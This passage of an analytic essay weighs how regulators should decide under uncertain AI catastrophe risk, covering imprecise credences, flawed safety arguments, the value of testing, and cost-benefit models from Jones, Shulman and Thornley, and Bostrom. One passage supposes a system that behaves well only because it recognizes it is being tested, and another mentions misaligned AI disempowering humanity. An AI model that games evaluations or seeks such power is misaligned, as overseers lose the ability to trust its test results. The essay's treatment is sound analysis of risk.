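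People may make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has fixed the odds, a simpler explanation that the encyclopedia attributes to some economists. A regulator has a similar reason for caution, since the company asking for permission usually knows more about its system than the regulator does. But that knowledge gap is itself evidence about the risk, and the regulator can use it to raise a single probability.

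### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that nobody has given an acceptable account of how a person with an imprecise credence should act. Suppose someone offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga concludes that a rational person who knows both offers are coming and cares only about money will take at least one. Anyone with an exact probability does so, because Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But under the permissive rule, a person whose credence is 10% to 80% may refuse Bet A because the chance might be 80%, and then refuse Bet B because it might be 10%.

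A regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose one AI system is already in use and a second, with the same unknown *p*, is waiting for approval. A safeguard that would remove the first system's risk costs 0.4 units. The regulator declines to buy it because *p* might be below 0.4%, then refuses the second system because *p* might be above 1%. For every value of *p* in the range, buying the safeguard and approving the second system would have been better on average than doing neither, by 0.6 units.

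Elga considers several ways to forbid such pairs of choices. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, which would be about 5% for the regulator. But if the evidence doesn't justify an exact belief, it is strange for it to justify exact betting odds. Another is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the person's credence to 60–80%, which makes Bet B attractive. However, refusing a bet provides no evidence about the weather.

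A third proposal is that anyone who refuses Bet A should plan to accept Bet B and then keep to the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Her possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not she was offered Bet A earlier, so Elga thinks that an offer she has already refused can't change what it is rational for her to do now. He makes the same objection to a rule that judges whole sequences of choices.

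Defenders of imprecise credences have answered in different ways. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, since nothing obliges them to use the same probability twice. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that someone with an imprecise credence can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Some theorists hold that keeping to a plan can be rational even when breaking it would serve a person's desires equally well at the time. According to the encyclopedia, a difficulty about decisions also needn't be a defect in a theory of belief.

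The most damaging reply to the original argument is that the worst-case rule avoids the trap if the person looks ahead, which Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The person can foresee that after taking Bet A they would also take Bet B, because the pair guarantees $5, and that after refusing Bet A they would refuse Bet B and get nothing, so they take both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, had also argued that Elga's case fell short. In the regulator's version, a regulator following the worst-case rule buys the safeguard and refuses the second system, as someone certain that *p* was 10% would.

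Grilo (2026) endorses Elga's conclusion in a forum post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Grilo uses it to dismiss the worry that altruists know too little about the consequences of their actions to prefer one action to another.

Elga's bets give a regulator a good reason not to apply the permissive rule case by case. An agency makes many related decisions, often years apart and under different officials, who could justify each one with a different part of the range. Using one probability throughout prevents this. But a regulator who used 0.32% for every decision would be consistent and still understate the expected harm more than fourfold under the log-scale spread.

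### An exact number and how easily it would move

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes that forecasters give an exact number and avoid implying that they know more than they do by saying how far more evidence or thought would probably move it. For example, someone might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that five more hours of work would probably change this estimate by six percentage points.

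Lewis calls a forecast resilient if more evidence would hardly move it. A 50% forecast that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, but a 50% forecast that it is before noon in an unfamiliar town isn't, because a quick search would move it to nearly 0% or 100%.

Rounding 12% to "about 10%" lowers the estimate by a sixth without showing how uncertain it is. Lewis argues that rounding must make even mediocre forecasters at least slightly less accurate, although the Good Judgment Project's data often showed no loss for ordinary volunteers. If rounding changes a decision, that suggests the estimate needs more work, but the unrounded number is still the best one to use when there is no time for that.

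Statements about resilience are also easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. If a forecaster says that a month of study will typically change an estimate by half, colleagues can compare the estimates before and after that month, without waiting to see whether a disaster happens.

But a forecaster has to state resilience carefully when the probability is small. Suppose the regulator says "1.45%, but a month of testing would either double or halve it". If doubling and halving were equally likely, the average estimate after testing would be 1.81%, so the regulator should already be using 1.81%. An estimate of 1.45% is consistent only if the regulator thinks halving is twice as likely as doubling. An estimate near zero has more room to rise than to fall, so the regulator should expect small falls more often than large rises.

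Lewis's proposal doesn't remove Joyce's objection, because the regulator still had to choose a method of averaging to get 1.45%. But it does let the regulator state its decision and the weakness of the evidence in the same sentence. If the regulator also publishes the range and the method, a critic who prefers a different method can recalculate the result.

### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

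Sometimes a regulator receives a very low number instead of a wide range. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe if flawed) × *P*(flawed).

Suppose a company's analysts calculate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that their argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe happens is then 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. The case where the argument is right adds only about one in a million, so the overall probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the company's figure. It would hardly change if the analysts had calculated one in a billion instead.

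A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory and knew the stakes, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one type of lithium.

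The correction came out of a debate about whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a collider in New York below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. People could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the analysis assumed. They repaired the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

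*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference on such risks spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on how likely the argument behind the number is to be wrong.

Doubt about an argument could lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. If the calculated risk is 10%, a 1% chance of error makes little difference either way. Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the right estimate would be about one in ten million.

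The hardest term to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know this number for colliders. A critic could make any activity look unacceptable by choosing a high value. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel. This reply depends on the lack of a plausible mechanism, but people have described possible mechanisms for AI and disagree about how likely they are.

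A second argument can lower the estimated risk substantially if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company has two arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and either one, if sound, shows that the risk is one in a million. If they are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, and the corrected probability falls to about two in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both arguments, such as a shared assumption about what attackers want, the corrected probability is about 12 in a million. Backup pumps in a reactor can also fail together from a shared cause.

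The correction also gives a meaning to the weights on the best and worst cases. Suppose the company argues that *p* is 0.01%, and the regulator thinks *p* would be 10% if that argument were wrong. The weight on the worst case is then the chance that the argument is wrong, and the regulator should allow the release only if that chance is below 9.9%. This chance is easier to discuss than a general preference for caution, because reviewers can look for errors in the argument and ask how often similar arguments have failed.

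A regulator should apply the correction to calculated estimates, such as those from the risk models that multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success, rather than to every low number. A superforecaster who says 0.38% has presumably already allowed for being wrong about how AI works, so correcting the forecast again would count that doubt twice.

### What waiting and testing are worth

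A regulator that uses the mean would refuse the release, and refusing is worth 0. If a perfect test could reveal *p* first, the regulator would release the system in the two-thirds of cases where *p* is below 1%, and gain 0.785 units on average in those cases. The test is therefore worth up to 0.52 units, more than half the benefit of the release. If the regulator instead knew that *p* was exactly 1.45%, it would still refuse, but the test would be worth nothing and there would be no reason to keep investigating.

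Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test shows only whether *p* is above or below 1%, and is wrong a given share of the time in either direction.

| Error rate | Estimate of *p* after a reassuring result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21% | 0.52 units |
| 10% | 0.41% | 0.37 units |
| 30% | 0.87% | 0.08 units |
| Above 35% | Above 1% | 0 |

If the test's error rate is above 35%, the regulator would refuse the release even after a reassuring result, so running the test is pointless. A delay that loses a tenth of the system's benefits would reduce the value of the test with a 10% error rate from 0.37 units to about 0.31, so waiting for it would still be worthwhile.

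The worst-case rule can make testing look useless. If a test is sometimes wrong, a reassuring result doesn't rule out a 10% probability. So if a regulator removes probabilities from the range only when the evidence makes them impossible, they will refuse release whatever the result. Mahtani describes an extreme version, in which someone starts with a range covering every possible bias of a coin. After 24 heads in a row, the person's credence that the next toss will land heads still runs from 0 to 100%, because the tosses don't rule out any bias strictly between those limits. One solution is to drop probabilities that fit the evidence very badly, but then someone has to choose the cutoff.

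New evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose a regulator has no idea whether some claim is true, so their probability for it is anywhere from 0 to 100%, but a friend knows the answer. The friend covers both sides of a fair coin, writes the correct answer ("true" or "false") on the heads side and the other word on the tails side, and tosses it. Before looking, the regulator gives heads a 50% chance. If the coin shows "true", it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The regulator's probability for heads therefore widens to 0–100%, matching their probability for the claim. The same thing happens if the coin shows "false".

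This can make someone pay to avoid information. A bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 before the regulator looks at the coin. Once the regulator has looked, the worst-case rule rejects the bet whichever word is showing. A regulator who follows the rule would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga's errata mention this kind of behavior as a drawback of the rule.

Someone with exact probabilities who maximizes expected value never has a reason to do this. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information can't lower such a person's expected result. Pedersen and Wheeler use the name "Good's Principle" for the corresponding advice to delay a final decision if one can first learn the outcome of a relevant experiment at no cost. According to the encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele think defenders of imprecise credences can save part of Good's result.

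The coin is artificial, but an AI test can be ambiguous in a similar way. A system that behaves well may be safe, or it may have recognized the test. If the regulator has no idea whether the system can recognize tests, a good result might leave the regulator less sure what to believe. In that case, it may be better to first find out whether the system can tell a test from ordinary use.

The most valuable tests are those that could move the estimate past 1%, since learning that *p* is 0.05% instead of 0.2% wouldn't change the decision. In Bates's simulation, one of the questions that best separated low-risk from high-risk cases was whether a misaligned AI would gain enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is in a low-risk or high-risk case, because the right precautions for each are so different.

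The regulator would learn much less from releasing the system and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If none happened, the estimated risk of a second, identical release would fall only from 1.45% to 1.39%. It would take 11 releases in a row without a catastrophe to bring the estimate below 1%.

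## Cost-benefit arguments about AI catastrophe

The regulator's break-even probability of 1% came from the assumption that a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the AI system did good. In a real decision, someone has to estimate both the harm and the benefit. Governments already make such estimates for roads and air pollution by putting a price on small changes in people's risk of death.

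### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies infer it mainly from the extra pay for risky jobs. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

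If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US income per head (about $85,000). Removing a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000, and a one-in-a-million risk $10. The rule fails for large risks, since few people could pay the $1 million it implies for a 10% risk. It is most reliable for risks of around 0.01%, but forecasts of catastrophe are especially hard to check at that level.

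These sums are for removing the whole risk. Halving a 0.1% risk is worth $5,000 per person, and so is cutting a 1% risk by a twentieth. To judge whether a policy is worth its cost, one therefore needs to know both how large the risk is and how much the policy would reduce it.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption per person by *g* = 10% a year, and each year of use carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. The probability that humanity survives *T* years is e^(−*δT*), and consumption is then e^(*gT*) times today's. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

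Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the annual risk, *δ*, times *v* is less than *g*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With *g* at 10%, people should start using the AI only if the annual risk is below 10% / 6, or about 1.7%. As they get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar, so they should stop using the AI when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

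How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which describes how quickly extra income loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, but if it is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit. The table shows how long people should use the AI and the total extinction risk they would accept. The last row applies Jones's formula to a lower risk than the ones he used.

| Annual risk | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
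|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or more | Never use it | Never use it | Never use it |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |

With *γ* = 1, doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal time using AI from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both probabilities to illustrate the trade-off, but many forecasters couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. In the 0.1% row, *γ* = 1 implies accepting a 61% chance of extinction to become extremely rich. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to distrust *γ* = 1. With *γ* = 2 or 3, when the annual risk is ten times lower, people use the AI about six times as long, and the total risk they accept falls by less than half.

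Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and does nothing else, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with *γ* = 2 and 1.9% with *γ* = 3. Even infinite income would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI raises growth to 10% and also halves death rates, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%, because a longer life makes up for a risk of death in a way that extra income can't.

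The estimates of the two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fall on opposite sides of the lower limits. If AGI exists by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. If AI brings only growth, the superforecasters should accept it and the experts should refuse it, whether *γ* is 2 or 3. If AI also doubles life expectancy, both groups should accept it, as should someone who puts the risk at 10%, so the assumption about medicine matters more than the disagreement about the probability.

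The second model allows only two choices, using AI now or never using it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's work to include pauses. In 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results and that, with the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks what they should pay to make it safer. He starts with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

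In his main example, nothing can remove half of the AI risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If a country spends a share *s* of GDP each year for ten years, an initial risk *r* therefore falls to

*r* × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10*s*)).

The best *s* is the one at which an extra dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. The middle column of the table shows the results of Jones's formula. He reports the figures for 2% and below, and the other two were calculated from the same formula.

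| Extinction risk without spending | Share of GDP to spend each year, by Jones's formula | The same, with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% |
| 5% | 33% | 8% |
| 2% | 23% | 0 |
| 1% | 16% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

A check in dollars suggests that the figures in the middle column are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers a 1% risk to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only $33,000. The formula appears to mix units. It counts spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times as valuable as Jones intended. Correcting this, as the last column does, raises the lowest risk at which any spending is worthwhile from about 0.24% to about 2.4%.

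Even after the correction, spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile at a 1% risk, because the result depends just as much on what the money achieves. A year of US GDP is about $28 trillion. If $280 billion could halve the removable risk instead, some spending would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.024%. Nobody has the data to settle which figure is closer to the truth.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even at a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. It is therefore an upper limit on spending and doesn't show that any particular program is worth its price.

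### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a set of measures to prevent catastrophes would pass the cost-benefit tests that US agencies use. The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as at least five billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

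Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average, which is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the test ignores benefits to future generations. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

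To break even, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley derive a total risk of 1.85% per decade from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the measures would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk is ten times lower, they would have to remove about a third, and if it is a hundred times lower, the package couldn't break even by removing all of it.

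The weakest step is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and to judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That judgment is another low-probability forecast, even harder to check than the estimate of the risk itself, so Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation.

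But the pandemic measures, which make up most of the cost, would pass a cost-benefit test without that forecast, even if AI never helps anyone make a virus. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

### What delay costs

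Slowing AI down can also lead to deaths, if AI would have prevented them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure aging and most diseases.

His simplest model counts only the remaining years of people alive today, who have about 40 each on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

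A 1,400-year life is a very optimistic assumption, but the conclusion holds even if it is unlikely. If a successful launch had only a 1% chance of giving people such long lives and otherwise changed nothing, average life expectancy after success would be about 54 years, and the acceptable risk would still be 25%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better than either. Each year of waiting reduces the expected gain by about 2.4%, because about one person in 40 dies that year. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different starting risks. The last column shows the risk below which Bostrom's formula favors launching at once.

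| Yearly fall in risk | 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | Launch at once below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In this model, someone who puts the risk at 1% or at 0.01% should launch immediately unless safety is improving extremely fast. The exact estimate matters when it is between about 1% and 50%. Bostrom prefers to pause late, once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by contrast, a month's delay is most valuable at the start of the takeoff period and does more harm than good after about 16 months, because the existing AI is already dangerous by then.

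Readers who discussed *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected mainly that it counts only the lifespans of living people. One argued that this choice determines the answer in advance. Others pointed out that people want their children and humanity to survive, that some outcomes could be worse than death, and that ordinary medicine might also extend life. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a fuller moral view and didn't endorse it as the whole. The first objection is the strongest, because if future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss than 40 years per person, while a few years' delay is a comparatively small loss to those generations.

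### Policies that depend on the estimate and policies that don't

The next table compares four policies, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone but counting only American lives, at $10 million each. The first cost is Shulman and Thornley's upper figure for AI safety and governance, and the others are invented. The last four columns show what share of the risk each policy must remove to be worth its cost.

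| Policy | Cost per American | If the risk is 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion for AI safety | $30 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| A delay costing 1% of a year's income | $850 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% | 85% |
| A delay costing 10% of a year's income | $8,500 | 0.9% | 9% | 85% | Impossible |
| A ban costing 10% of income for 20 years | $170,000 | 17% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

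The safety program passes the cost-benefit test at almost any estimate of the risk, provided the research works at all. Under Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions about the value of lives, the timing of benefits and the proportion of people who would die, the shares in that row would be about five times larger. If the risk were 0.01%, the program would then have to remove about 15% of it, which is demanding but not absurd.

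A long ban passes a cost-benefit test only if the estimated risk of catastrophe is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries deciding whether to stop building superintelligence, and finds that a pause serves a country's own interest only when the risk is above a certain threshold. It uses a catastrophe risk of 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% could accept the model and still oppose the ban. The shorter delays fall between these cases, so a better forecast would be most useful for deciding on them.

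A higher estimate of the risk doesn't justify a policy that would increase it. Bostrom argues that a pause could backfire by moving work to less careful countries or to the military, or by letting computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. If a pause raises the risk, it does more damage when the estimated risk is 10% than when it is 0.1%. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show both that the risk is large and that a pause would reduce it.

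### Infinite losses

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes, including extreme climate change, might be infinite. This is because a dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, and its value can rise faster than the probability of extreme poverty falls.

If each tenfold fall in income is ten times less likely than the last but makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable, each more extreme case adds ten times as much to the average value of a dollar, and the total is infinite. If each tenfold fall were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, each case would add only a tenth as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. In Weitzman's model, the probability falls so slowly that the total is always infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything to have slightly more in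 the worst case.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that this depends on a dollar's value rising without limit as income approaches zero, which doesn't match how people behave. People accept small risks of death for modest sums, so they don't treat even their own death as infinitely bad. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that capping this value removes the infinity. Weitzman agreed that a realistic calculation needs some limit, but pointed out that the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

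If only people now alive are counted, the value of a statistical life limits how much preventing extinction is worth. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore worth $80 billion, or $10 per person. That would justify a serious research program, but not giving up much of the world's income.

### Pascal's wager and future lives

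The stakes grow further if we count people who might live in the future. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that anyone who thinks there is some chance that God exists should try to believe, because an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. A standard objection is that a different god might punish that belief, so the same calculation also gives an infinite reason not to believe.

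Arguments about extinction can have a similar structure but use very large finite numbers. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses an estimate by Bostrom that the future could hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point still saves 10^30 lives on average. (Bostrom's own figure for the lives saved is smaller, at 10^20.) On this view, a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth more than saving everyone alive today for certain.

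Shulman and Thornley think this argument is too demanding for a democratic government to use. It would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject that. They recommend that people who care about the far future support ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think would reduce risk nearly as much.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

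One way to escape such conclusions is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Buffon thought such a man could disregard it. With that cutoff, a government would ignore a one-in-a-million AI risk but not the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

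The result of applying a cutoff depends on how someone divides up the risk. Suppose AI could cause extinction in 1,000 different ways, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance. Each would be below the cutoff, but together they make a risk of about 1%. Similarly, if a million companies each took a one-in-a-million risk, there would be a 63% chance of at least one disaster, though each company could call its own risk negligible.

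A cutoff could also apply to how much an action changes the risk, but it would then rule out many sensible policies. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $10 billion AI safety program needs to lower the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000, to break even. Under Buffon's rule, the government would treat that reduction as zero, even if the risk itself were 10%.

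Rejecting cutoffs also leads to a problem. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of swaps, each of which makes a benefit slightly less likely but vastly larger. Each swap looks reasonable, but someone who accepts them all ends up with almost no chance of any benefit. To avoid this, a person has to either refuse a swap at some point, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point.

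*Exceeding Expectations* proposes ruling out an option only if some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. This rule uses no cutoff. When people are already very uncertain about how good the world will be, it often agrees with maximizing expected value for moderate probabilities. But it leaves people free to turn down a vanishingly small chance of an enormous benefit.

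### Thorstad on the size of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates of the stakes are too high. People who want to prioritize extinction risk often say that the risk is high. If it stays high after this century, humanity probably won't last long, so surviving this century is worth less than they suppose.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1% per century, eliminating this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, which is valuable but not astronomical. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about five years in the first case, but a century in the second.

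The stakes are astronomical only if the risk is high now and will soon become extremely low. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk per century must be below about one in two million. Some people think a safe superintelligence could reduce the risk that much by preventing wars and other disasters. That is possible, but it is a further forecast about the distant future, and any calculation that multiplies by 10^52 lives depends on it. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect Jones's main results or Shulman and Thornley's package, because these count only people alive now or soon.

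### Why one in a million differs from 1%

Removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, so the lives of people alive today are enough to justify large precautions. This conclusion doesn't depend on how much future generations matter, how slowly the probability of extreme losses falls as the losses grow, or where to put a cutoff. At a risk of one in a million, the same calculation gives $10 per person, and anyone who wants to justify a much larger sacrifice has to rely on a disputed argument about one of those questions.

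A probability of one in a million is also much easier to claim than one of 1%. At most 100 mutually exclusive ways for humanity to end can each have a 1% chance, so someone who claims that much for AI has to explain why its share should be so large. A million different stories could each have a one-in-a-million chance, and no government could afford to make great sacrifices for all of them.
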